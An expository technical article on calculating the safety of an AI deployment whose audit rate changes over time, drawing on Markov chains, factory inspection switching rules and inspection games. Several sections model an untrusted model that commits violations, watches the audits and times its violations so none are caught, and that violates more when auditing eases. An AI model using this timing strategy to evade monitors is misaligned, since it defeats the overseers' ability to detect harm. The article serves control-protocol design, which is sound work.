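# Estimating the safety of an AI deployment when its oversight changes over time

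## How oversight that changes over time affects safety estimates

An AI control protocol is a set of rules for which of an AI model's actions are checked, who checks them, and what happens after a check. It is meant to keep a deployment safe even if the model is untrustworthy. Many protocols change during the deployment. Overseers may check closely for a month and then ease off on a fixed date, or they may check less as good results accumulate and more after something goes wrong. Both kinds of change make it harder to estimate how likely the whole deployment is to pass without serious undetected harm.

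A deployment here is a long series of tasks, such as a hundred thousand programming jobs that a company gives an AI agent over a year. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The model inside the agent is untrusted, meaning only that its overseers cannot assume it is well-intentioned. It may occasionally commit a violation, an act that the oversight exists to prevent or catch, such as planting a security flaw in the code. An audit is a close check of one task or action that can reveal a violation. Audits take expert time, so the overseers usually audit only some of the tasks. The audit rate is the share of tasks they audit at a given time, and the audit budget is the total number of audits available to them.

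Before a deployment, developers can rehearse it with a blue team that designs and runs the oversight and a red team that plays a misbehaving model. They want to estimate deployment-level safety, the probability that the whole deployment passes without serious undetected harm. But nobody can rehearse a hundred thousand tasks for every new model, and outside testers often get only a short testing window, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes. Developers therefore have to estimate the safety of a long deployment from a short test.

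### Risk under constant oversight

The easy case is one where nothing changes. Suppose each task carries the same probability p of undetected harm, independently of all the others. One task passes without harm with probability 1 − p, two tasks with probability (1 − p)², and n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one undetected harm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 100,000, the average number of undetected harms is one. The chance of at least one is about 63%, so deployment-level safety is about 37%. If p is ten times smaller, the chance of harm falls to about 10%, and if p is ten times larger, harm is almost certain. An error in p that no ordinary test would detect can therefore determine whether the deployment is judged safe.

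The probability p already accounts for oversight. It equals v(1 − ad), where v is the probability that a task contains a harmful violation, a is the audit rate, and d is the probability that an audit catches a violation if there is one. If v is 1 in 50,000, half of tasks are audited, and audits are perfect, then p is 1 in 100,000, as in the example. If the overseers stop auditing, p doubles and the chance of harm over the deployment rises from 63% to 86%.

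The same arithmetic is common in work on AI reliability. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies it to agents that fail to finish long tasks. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord offered the constant rate as a baseline for measuring deviations and did not claim that it holds exactly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses an even simpler version, multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability per query to get the expected number of failures.

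The formula depends on several assumptions, some much more fragile than others. The assumption that every task has the same p matters least, because if the values differ in a known way, one can multiply the different terms. Independence is a bigger worry. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested it on 23,392 runs of ten open-source models and found systematic violations. The paper also cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, succeeded at 61% of a set of retail customer-service tasks on one try, but succeeded on all eight of eight tries at only 25%. Eight independent tries at 61% would all succeed only about 2% of the time. Presumably some tasks were easy for the model, and it got them right nearly every time.

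If a deployment keeps drawing fresh tasks from the same mixture, the average p still gives the right answer despite these differences. It goes wrong when many tasks or steps share a cause of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in coding and tool-use work, agents make errors at a higher rate after a first error than before it, and therefore recommends treating all the steps of a task as one cluster. These findings are about ordinary mistakes, and deliberate violations could cluster more or less than those do.

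Even a long record may not reveal whether the failure rate is constant. Ord (2026) concluded that it probably isn't, and that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data cannot support this conclusion. Even if each task has its own constant failure rate, the pooled rate across many tasks will decline, because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones remain. The pooled rate can follow the same curve even when the rate within each task rises. Repeated runs of the same task can separate these possibilities, but only under further assumptions that the data cannot check. Similarly, when incidents become rarer over time across a set of deployments, each deployment may be getting safer, or the dangerous ones may have failed already.

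Finally, p has to be estimated, and tests are often too short to show that it is very small. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a robotics test in which a skill had to complete 100 episodes without a safety stop. By the constant-risk formula, a skill that triggers a stop 1% of the time passes this test with probability 37%. Even a perfect score only gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the stop rate, far too high to establish a p of 1 in 100,000. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that twenty successes in a row leave an upper bound of about 14%, and only if the trials are independent and run "with a fixed protocol". That bound doesn't apply if the oversight changes, because the protocol is then no longer fixed.

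### Scheduled and adaptive changes

A scheduled change happens at a date or task count fixed in advance. A shop owner follows a schedule by counting a new cashier's till every evening for the first month and once a week after that. An adaptive change depends on what the overseers have observed so far. For example, under ISO's international standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), factory inspection tightens when quality gets worse and loosens when it stays good. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspectors move from normal to tightened inspection if they reject two batches out of five or fewer in a row, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. They also return from reduced to normal inspection after rejecting one batch.

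In medicine, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* covers adaptive trials, which change after an interim look at the data in ways the researchers specified beforehand. The rule for changing the trial is known from the start, though nobody knows then which branch of it the trial will follow.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had both scheduled and adaptive changes in oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced a scheduled change. From August 14, an automated check, instead of the user, would review actions in new sessions on several subscription plans. Oversight also adapts within a session. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. Both are examples of a nonstationary policy, a decision rule whose choices depend on the time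 or the history as well as on the task.

When oversight follows a schedule, each task has its own probability of undetected harm, p₁, p₂ and so on, and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The tasks can still be independent, at least as long as the model does not time its violations to the schedule, whereas an adaptive rule makes them depend on one another.

For example, in a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 tasks, each task has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a violation, whatever the overseers do, and an audit always detects a violation. The overseers audit all of the first 1,000 tasks. If they find a violation, they keep auditing everything, so no violation goes undetected. If they find none, they audit a random half of the remaining tasks. The chance of finding none in the first 1,000 tasks is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. The remaining 99,000 tasks will then contain about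 99 undetected violations on average, so at least one is practically certain. The overall chance of an undetected violation is therefore about 13.5%.

The constant-risk formula gives badly wrong answers for the same deployment. Averaged over the two cases, the probability of undetected harm on a task after the first thousand is about 1 in 7,400. With that value of p, the formula gives a chance of harm above 99.99%, which is much too high. With a value of p from the first thousand tasks, where the overseers catch everything, it gives zero, which is much too low. The averaged p gives the wrong probability of having no undetected violations, but it does give the right expected number, about 13, because averages add up whether or not the events are independent.

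The model in this example behaves the same way on every task, so the dependence between tasks comes entirely from the oversight. The result of the first thousand tasks sets the audit rate for all later ones. If we learn that task 50,000 ended in an undetected violation, we can infer that the first thousand tasks were clean and that the overseers are now skipping half of their checks. The risk on task 50,001 is then 1 in 1,000, more than seven times the average.

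This is a case of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on the order and results of earlier events. Page (2006) recounts in *Path Dependence* that the idea began with the thought that a few small early shocks could alter the course of history. Some writers prefer a narrower meaning. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* reserves the term for processes in which early conditions continue to matter, and uses another for those in which only recent history matters. Oversight rules can be of either kind. On a factory line, five good batches end tightened inspection, whereas in the invented deployment the first thousand tasks matter until the end. The broad meaning is more useful here because both kinds of rule break independence. The order of results can matter as well as their number. For example, two rejected batches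 tighten the inspection only if they are close together. Calculating with such a rule requires tracking the protocol state, which is everything about the past that the rule uses to choose its next action.

### Changes in the oversight, the model and the tasks

This section covers oversight that changes during a deployment. The model and the tasks can also change, which complicates the analysis.

Overseers often loosen their oversight on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to relax approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, instead of setting its autonomy permanently. Users do something similar without any written rule. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. As they gained experience,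 users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%, so they partly changed how they oversaw it.

Oversight can also weaken while the rule stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, argues that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. A test by Anthropic provides some evidence for this. Human reviewers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In the formula, a stays at 1 and d drops. This raises p by only about 14%, because the reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

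The model can change as well as its oversight. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes a frozen system, which treats every query independently, from systems that adapt within a session, through memory that lasts across sessions, or through changes to the model's parameters. An adaptive system can respond differently to the same request a month later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Many users who push back on a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and the original safety test no longer describes its behavior. The essay says frontier models were not yet learning this way at scale. Ordinary updates are a more immediate problem.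 *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found that none fully connected the model in the published safety evaluation to the model customers were using.

Tasks also change over time. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspects that people also moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Any of this can change v and make the evidence used by an adaptive rule harder to interpret. If the overseers find half as many violations this month, the model may have improved or the tasks may have become easier, but halving the audit rate would produce the same drop.

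### Two questions and the evidence on them

This raises the questions of how to calculate deployment-level safety when the oversight changes over time, and when a shortcut gives the right answer. The shortcut is a simple simulation that draws task outcomes independently from short test runs, applies the oversight rule to them, and repeats this many times. It would work in the invented deployment because the rule depends on history but the model's behaviour does not. It is much less clear whether it would work if the model behaves differently once audits become less frequent, since the short test runs may not include that behaviour.

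Mathematical models give exact answers to both questions, but only under their assumptions. Statistical methods show how much can be concluded from a record of audits, including about an audit rule that nobody has tried yet. Laboratory experiments can test whether behaviour responds to past audits by changing only the audit rule, but they use small stakes and human subjects. Field records of pollution inspections involve real stakes and cover many years, but inspectors choose whom to visit, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Records of AI deployments are the most directly relevant evidence, but they are still limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists when and how oversight shifts in real use among its research priorities.

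## Calculating outcomes when behaviour does not respond to oversight

In the invented deployment of 100,000 tasks, only the audit rate links the results of different tasks. Once we know whether the first thousand were clean, the results of the later tasks are independent of each other. We can therefore calculate outcomes exactly whenever the model's behaviour does not respond to oversight. The chance of a violation may vary from task to task, but it must not depend on what the overseers have done or found so far.

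### Adding the protocol state

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Task results under an adaptive rule do not usually form a Markov chain by themselves, because the latest result does not determine the current audit rate. Enlarging each state to include the protocol state makes the process a Markov chain.

The calculation starts with a list of states. Each combination of past facts that the rule depends on is one state, and there is also a harm state for deployments that have already had an undetected violation. A deployment never leaves the harm state, because later good behaviour cannot undo the harm.

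Next come the transition probabilities. With violation probability v, detection probability d and the current state's audit rate a, four things can happen on the next task:

- The model commits a violation and the overseers catch it, with probability vad.
- The model commits a violation and the overseers miss it, with probability v(1 − ad).
- The overseers audit a harmless task, with probability (1 − v)a.
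- The overseers skip a harmless task, with probability (1 − v)(1 − a).

The second event always leads to the harm state. The rule determines where the other events lead. If two of them lead to the same state, the probability of moving to that state is the sum of their probabilities.

The third step is the forward recursion. Write πₜ(s) for the probability that the deployment is in state s after t tasks, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ on one task. Then

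πₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ πₜ(s) P(s, s′)

The chance of being in s′ after the next task is the sum, over every state the deployment could be in now, of the chance of being in that state times the chance of moving from it to s′. All the probability begins in the starting state. After n tasks, the probability in the harm state is the chance of undetected harm, and deployment-level safety is one minus this probability. Summing πₜ(s)v(1 − ad) over all live states and tasks gives the same chance of undetected harm, and the separate terms show when the risk arises.

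A scheduled change in oversight needs no extra states, because the recursion can switch to a new set of transition probabilities at the scheduled task. With a thousand states and a hundred thousand tasks, the calculation takes about 400 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

### A schedule over 1,000 tasks

Take a deployment of 1,000 tasks in which an audit always catches a violation and the first catch ends the deployment. There are only three states: still running with no violation, stopped after a catch, and harmed. The first violation therefore decides everything. If the overseers audit that task, they shut the deployment down in time, and if they don't, the harm is done. The chance of undetected harm is the sum over all tasks of

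(chance that the first violation comes on task t) × (1 − audit rate on task t)

Suppose each task has a 0.001 chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63.2%. With a constant 30% audit rate, the overseers miss the first violation 70% of the time, so the chance of undetected harm is 44%.

Now suppose they audit 50% of tasks in the first half and 10% in the second, which takes the same 300 audits on average. The first violation has a 39.4% chance of falling in the first half, where they have a 50% chance of missing it, which contributes 19.7 percentage points. It has a 23.9% chance of falling in the second half, where they have a 90% chance of missing it, which contributes 21.5 points. In total, the chance that a violation occurs and they miss the first one is about 41%.

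Other ways of spending an average of 300 audits give quite different answers:

| Audit schedule | Chance of undetected harm |
|---|---|
| Every one of the first 300 tasks, then none | 37% |
| 50% in the first half, 10% in the second | 41% |
| 30% throughout | 44% |
| 10% in the first half, 50% in the second | 47% |
| None until the last 300 tasks, then all of them | 50% |

Early audits do better here because a catch ends the deployment, so an earlier catch removes more risk. If the deployment continued after a catch, the constant rate and the 50–10 schedule would both give about 50%.

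The timing of the violations matters even more. Suppose the expected number of violations is still one, but all the risk is in the first half, so that each of those 500 tasks has a 0.002 chance of a violation and the later ones have none. The 50–10 schedule then gives a 32% chance of undetected harm, compared with 57% if all the risk is in the second half. The constant 30% rate gives 44% in both cases. This effect does not depend on the stopping rule, unlike the effect of early catches, because audits only help on tasks where violations happen.

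The average audit rate should therefore weight each task by the chance that the first violation comes on that task, rather than weighting all tasks equally. If the risk of a violation is the same on every task, about 62% of first violations fall in the first half, so the weighted rate for the 50–10 schedule is 35%, compared with a plain average of 30%. Computing the weighted rate requires knowing when violations are likely, which is much harder to learn than the audit schedule.

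### An audit rate that follows the results

In an adaptive example, the overseers start by auditing half of all tasks. After two clean audits in a row they drop to 10%, and after any catch they return to 50% and start counting again. A catch no longer ends the deployment. Audits are still perfect, and each task has a 1% chance of a violation.

The rule depends on the current audit rate and, at the high rate, on whether the last audit was clean, so there are three live states, plus harm. At the high rate, the chance of a clean audit is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the chances of a caught violation and of a missed violation are 0.005 each. At the low rate, the chance of a caught violation is 0.001 and the chance of a missed violation is 0.009. The table gives the probability of moving from each row's state to each column's state.

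| From | High, no clean audit yet | High, one clean audit | Low | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, no clean audit yet | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.005 |
| High, one clean audit | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Low | 0.001 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.009 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 0.500 in the first cell combines two events, a skipped harmless task (0.495) and a catch (0.005), since both leave the count at zero. Applying the recursion gives these probabilities:

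| After task | High, no clean audit yet | High, one clean audit | Low | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4950 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.2525 | 0.4925 | 0.2450 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.1289 | 0.3688 | 0.4864 | 0.0159 |
| 100 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.4105 | 0.5878 |

For example, the deployment can be at the low rate on task 3 either by moving there from the second state, with probability 0.4925 × 0.495, or by already being there and staying, with probability 0.2450 × 0.99. The total probability is 0.4864.

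After 100 tasks, the chance of undetected harm is about 59%. It would be 60% with a constant 10% audit rate and 39% with a constant 50% rate, so this rule is barely better than auditing at 10% from the start. Two clean audits take only about four tasks, and a model that violates 1% of the time will nearly always pass both. At the low rate, the overseers miss nine violations for every one they catch, so the harm usually happens before a catch can tighten the auditing.

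A more basic problem with this example is that it also treats v as known and fixed, so overseers learn nothing from a catch and have no reason to audit more after one. Overseers adapt because they are unsure of v. Suppose they think it equally likely that the model never commits violations and that it does so on 2% of tasks. The average is still 1%, but putting 1% into the table would be a mistake because all the tasks share the same unknown v. The correct method is to run the recursion once for each possibility and average the results. The chance of harm is zero in the first case and 83% in the second, so the answer is about 42% rather than 59%.

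### When the state grows too large

The number of states depends on how much of the past the rule uses. A rule that counts up to twenty consecutive clean audits needs about twenty states. If the number of audits is limited, each state must also record how many are left. With twenty run lengths and 300 remaining audits, that makes roughly 6,000 states, which is still easy to compute.

The calculation is harder when the audit rate depends on a moving window, such as how many of the last 100 audits found a violation. Each new audit pushes the oldest result out of the window, so updating the count requires knowing what that result was. The state therefore has to include all 100 results in order, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10³⁰, which is too many to list. If the overseers rely on their general impression of the logs, there may be no definite list of states.

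Many windows need fewer states than they seem to, though. For example, the factory rule tightens inspection when inspectors reject two lots out of five. Five results can form 32 patterns, but until the rule triggers, the calculation needs only five states to track whether inspectors rejected one of the last four lots and, if so, which one. When the states can't be reduced like this, one can replace the window with a running score, accept an approximation, or simulate the deployment many times instead of calculating the answer exactly.

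### Switching rules in factory inspection

Quality engineers faced these problems long before anyone audited AI agents. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), usually known as Military Standard 105D, set out how closely buyers should inspect successive lots from the same supplier. Inspectors draw a random sample from each lot and accept the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. The buyer chooses an acceptable quality level (AQL), which is the highest average percentage of defective items that counts as satisfactory.

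Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects, and reduced inspection uses a much smaller sample. For lots of 150 items and an AQL of 4%, inspectors at the normal level sample 20 items and allow up to two defects. Under tightened inspection they allow only one, and under reduced inspection they sample eight items.

The military cancelled the last revision of its standard in 1995, as EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105 Rev. E* records, and referred buyers to a civilian successor. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces ISO's current standard to the same origin. The two sets of switching rules are still close, as the 1963 text and the chart from SQC Online show:

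| Change | Military Standard 105D | ISO 2859-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five consecutive lots rejected | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots rejected |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots accepted | Five consecutive lots accepted |
| Tightened to a stop | Ten consecutive lots on tightened inspection | Five lots rejected while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row accepted with few enough defects in total, steady production, and the responsible authority's agreement | A switching score of at least 30 |
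| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected or borderline, irregular production, or another good reason | One lot rejected |

The 2026 edition from ISO adds another level for consistently good suppliers, at which inspectors skip randomly chosen lots. This makes the scheme more like an AI audit that covers only some tasks. Under the older rules, inspectors sampled every lot, and only the sample size and the number of tolerated defects changed.

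*A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, by Brown and Rutemiller, sets out to calculate the long-run cost of the standard's rules. It estimates that more than 13,000 factories in the western world were buying or selling under the standard by the early 1970s. Brown and Rutemiller built a separate chain for each level of inspection and a small chain for moves between the levels. The chain for tightened inspection needs states for zero to four accepted lots in a row, and a fifth returns inspection to normal. The chain for reduced inspection is simpler because one bad lot ends reduced inspection.

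Normal inspection was the hard part to calculate because it limits total defects over ten lots. If ten accepted lots in a row contain too many defects, inspectors check again after each new lot, using a moving window that drops the oldest lot and adds the newest. Ten accepted lots can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of defect counts under a plan that tolerates two defects per lot, and about 26 billion under one that tolerates ten.

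Brown and Rutemiller avoided listing the sequences by putting all of these cases into one state, "ten accepted lots with too many defects". They separately worked out how long inspection stays in that state and how it leaves, by tracking the probabilities of different defect totals as new lots replaced old ones. This makes the chain semi-Markov, which means that the probability of leaving a state can depend on how long the process has been in it. The state was common. In one of their examples, with quality exactly at the AQL, only 8.9% of runs of ten accepted lots met the limit at the first opportunity.

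The switching rules change the acceptance curve, which gives the share of lots accepted at each level of quality. Brown and Rutemiller's *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling* tabulates this curve for many plans. The table below covers a plan that samples 200 items, allows up to two defects, and has an AQL of 0.4%. The right-hand column gives the paper's results for the full scheme. The middle column gives the share of lots the normal plan would accept on its own, calculated with the Poisson approximation that the paper also uses.

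| Defect rate | Normal plan alone | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the AQL | 97% | 98% |
| Equal to the AQL | 95% | 95% |
| 1.2 times the AQL | 93% | 87% |
| Twice the AQL | 78% | 48% |
| Three times the AQL | 57% | 24% |

Switching makes the curve much steeper. Good suppliers have about as many lots accepted as before, but a supplier at twice the AQL goes from having most lots accepted to having most rejected.

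The 48% can be checked by hand. At twice the AQL, inspectors accept 78% of lots under normal inspection and 52% under tightened inspection. Normal inspection lasts about 12 lots on average before two rejections come close enough together to trigger tightened inspection. Tightened inspection then ends in a stop 87% of the time, because the run of five acceptances needed to return to normal inspection is unlikely within ten lots. Inspectors sample about 25 lots on average before a stop and reject about eight of them. Brown and Rutemiller assumed that the next ten lots would count as rejected and go through full inspection, after which sampling would resume. That leaves about 17 accepted lots out of 35, or 48%. Only about a third of the sampled lots fail, so much of the drop comes from the assumption about what happens after a stop. If overseers pause an AI deployment, its long-run figures will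 likewise depend heavily on when and how they restart it.

The first paper also found that the rules are hard on suppliers who deliver exactly the quality the buyer asked for. In some small-lot plans, about a quarter of lots at AQL quality end up under tightened inspection. Inspection costs are very sensitive to quality. With lots of 150 and an AQL of 4%, a supplier whose defect rate rises from 4% to 5% pays 67% more. When the inspection level depends on past results, a small error in the estimated defect rate can cause a large error in the forecast.

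The second paper compared the military rules with a Japanese revision and with a simpler rule that it proposed, which drops the limit on total defects. For the plan in the table, the simpler rule accepts 97% of lots at the AQL and 50% at twice the AQL, so it is slightly more lenient to both good and bad suppliers. It also turns normal inspection into an ordinary Markov chain, so the more complex semi-Markov calculation is unnecessary. ISO's switching score similarly condenses the record into one running number. Designers of an AI control protocol could also choose a rule with a short memory, which may be a little less precise but would let them calculate its effects.

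The same chains can also be used to calculate deployment-level safety, which is different from these long-run shares. In Brown and Rutemiller's model, any supplier with a defect rate above zero will eventually face a stop, with probability one. For suppliers at AQL quality, the expected wait ranges from 104 to 12,921 lots, depending on the plan. A deployment has a fixed length, so the relevant quantity is the probability of an event by the end of it, which requires running the forward recursion through to the last task.

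Brown and Rutemiller point out that if a supplier can put an upper bound on its defect rate, the curve gives an upper bound on the share of rejected lots. Under an adaptive rule, calculating an AI model's risk from the highest plausible v can badly underestimate it, because a lower v may be more dangerous. In the invented deployment, cutting the violation rate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 raises the chance of undetected harm from 13.5% to 82%, because the better-behaved model usually passes the initial check and then still has 99,000 tasks in which to cause harm. At 1 in a million the chance falls again, to about 5%. One therefore has to run the calculation over the whole range of plausible values.

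### Suppliers who react to the rule

All of these results assume that the defect rate stays the same when the inspection level changes, but the rules are partly meant to change it. The 1999 edition of the ISO scheme says its purpose is to induce suppliers to maintain quality through "economic and psychological pressure". An earlier ISO introduction to the scheme explains that returning from tightened inspection is deliberately hard because a supplier who has delivered bad lots loses the benefit of the doubt.

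If tighter inspection pressures suppliers to improve, the calculation overstates how often inspection stops. Suppliers may also become less careful when inspection is reduced, in which case the calculation understates how many defects get through during that period. We cannot tell from the chains which of these happens, because the defect rate is an input. We cannot tell from the long-run share of rejected lots either, since suppliers who react differently could have similar shares.

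The recursion can handle a model that reacts to oversight, if the reaction is known, by giving v a different value in each state. In the adaptive example, suppose the model commits violations on 1% of tasks at the high audit rate and on 2% at the low rate. The chance of undetected harm over 100 tasks rises from 59% to 83%. The states are the same as before and the arithmetic is no harder, but the developer also needs to know the violation rate under low auditing. A developer who ran every test at the high audit rate would measure 1% and predict 59%. If nobody knows how the model will react, one can instead look for the behaviour that would do the most harm under the rule, which turns the calculation into a game between the overseers and an opponent.

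## Limited inspections against an opponent who can watch them

The factory calculations took the defect rate as an input. In an inspection game, the inspected party knows how the inspector works and chooses when to break the rules. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from factory inspection because a production line has no strategic adversary. In an AI deployment, the overseers are the inspector, an audit is an inspection, and the untrusted model is the inspected party.

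*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives a one-period example. An inspectee who violates gains 2 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is one, while complying earns nothing. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who complied. The inspectee would always violate if the inspector never inspected, and would comply if the inspector always did, which would make the inspections wasteful. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, both randomise. The inspector inspects with probability 2/3, which makes violating worth as much as complying, and the inspectee violates with probability 1/4, which makes inspecting worth as much as not inspecting.

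### Dresher's game and von Stengel's generalisation

When there are more periods than inspections, the inspector also has to decide when to inspect. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspectee commits at most one violation and can count the inspections as they happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) allows several violations with different rewards. One example is a series of thefts of nuclear material, where the last theft is the most valuable because it completes a bomb.

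Suppose n periods and m inspections remain, and the inspectee still intends k violations, at most one per period. Both sides choose at the same time in each period. An inspection during a violation always catches it and ends the game. Otherwise the game continues with one period fewer. Let r₁, r₂, …, rₖ be the rewards for the remaining violations, in the order the inspectee would collect them. An inspectee caught at the next violation incurs a penalty of b·r₁, where b is the penalty factor, but keeps all earlier rewards. If b = 1, the penalty equals the reward the violation would have earned, and if b = 0, getting caught only ends the game.

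Let W(n, m, k) be the inspectee's expected gain when both sides play as well as they can. The basic version is zero-sum, so the inspector loses whatever the inspectee gains. Each period is then a two-by-two game with these gains for the inspectee:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | W(n − 1, m − 1, k) | −b·r₁ |
| Inspector does not inspect | W(n − 1, m, k) | r₁ + W(n − 1, m, k − 1) |

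Once the inspections run out, the inspectee collects one reward per period until the periods or the rewards are used up. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspectee complies and gains nothing.

To state the solution, write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, which is zero if i is larger than n, and let

s(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)

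von Stengel proved that the inspectee's expected gain is

W(n, m, k) = [r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + … + rₖC(n − k, m)] / s(n, m)

and that the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

The formula for the gain is easiest to understand when b = 0. Then s(n, m) is C(n, m), the number of ways to place m inspections in n periods, and C(n − 1, m) is the number of those placements that leave the first period uninspected. The first fraction is therefore the chance that a violation in the first period succeeds, the second is the chance that violations in the first two periods both succeed, and so on. A penalty increases the denominator and so reduces the gain.

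### Four periods and one inspection

In a game with four periods, one inspection, one intended violation with a reward of 1, and b = 1, the inspectee's expected gain is C(3, 1)/s(4, 1) = 3/(1 + 4) = 3/5 = 0.6. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/5. If the inspection is still unused, the probabilities of inspecting in the second, third and fourth periods are 1/4, 1/3 and 1.

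Working backwards from the end gives the same numbers. If only the last period remains and the inspection is unused, the inspector will certainly inspect, so the inspectee complies and gains 0. With two periods left and a chance p of an inspection now, violating now gains (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average. Complying now gains p on average, because an inspection now would let the inspectee violate uninspected in the last period. Both options gain 1/3 when p = 1/3. With three periods left, complying gains p + (1 − p)/3, which equals 1 − 2p at p = 1/4, and the gain is 1/2. With four periods left, p is 1/5 and the gain is 0.6. In each case, the inspectee would do better to violate immediately if p were lower and to wait if it were higher.

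These chances put the inspection in each of the first three periods with probability 1/5 and in the last with probability 2/5. The higher probability for the last period makes it less attractive for the inspectee to wait for the inspection to pass and then violate. If each period had probability 1/4, an inspectee who waited would gain 0.75 on average, because it would violate undetected three times out of four and comply when the inspection came in the last period. An inspectee who fixed the period of the violation in advance would also succeed three times out of four but would otherwise be caught, for an average gain of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

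Avenhaus and Krieger also solved a version in which the inspectee has to plan everything in advance, and their formula gives the inspectee a gain of 0.5 in this example. Being able to watch the inspections therefore raises the inspectee's gain by 0.25 if the inspector ignores this ability and by 0.1 if the inspector plans for it.

The inspectee's gain counts penalties as well as successes, so it is not the same as the chance of an undetected violation. The next table separates the two outcomes:

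| Inspectee's behaviour | Even spread | Best schedule for b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violates in the first period | 75% undetected, 25% caught | 80% undetected, 20% caught |
| Waits for the inspection, then violates | 75% undetected, none caught | 60% undetected, none caught |

The column for the even spread shows that extrapolating from catch rates can mislead. Suppose there are a hundred such deployments, and an analyst assumes three undetected violations for every catch because inspections cover a quarter of the periods. If the inspectees fix their timing in advance, there will be about 25 catches, and the analyst will correctly estimate 75 undetected violations. If they wait until after the inspection, there will be no catches, and the analyst will estimate zero undetected violations when there are still about 75.

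Estimating total violations by scaling up the number caught works only if inspections are as likely in periods with a violation as in periods without one. A developer could measure three misses per catch in a test where the red team cannot see the audits, but that ratio could not be used to estimate misses in a deployment where the model can see them. A fall in the catch rate could mean that the model is violating less often or that it is timing its violations better.

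### The worst case under a known rule

Overseers usually have a written inspection rule that was not derived by solving a game. Once that rule is fixed, only the model has choices to make, and we can find the most harmful ones by backward induction. This method starts at the last task and computes the model's worst behaviour at each step, whereas the forward recursion in the previous section starts at the first task and requires the model's behaviour as an input.

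Let Uₜ(s) be the highest chance of undetected harm by the end of the deployment, given that it is in state s after t tasks. This is 1 in the harm state. It is 0 in any other state once the tasks have run out or the overseers have shut the deployment down. For every earlier task,

Uₜ(s) = maxₓ Σ P(s, s′ | x) Uₜ₊₁(s′)

where x is what the model does on the next task, P(s, s′ | x) is the probability that this moves the deployment from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′. For each state, the calculation tries every option, keeps the worst result, and moves back one task. The value for the starting state at t = 0 is the worst case for the whole deployment.

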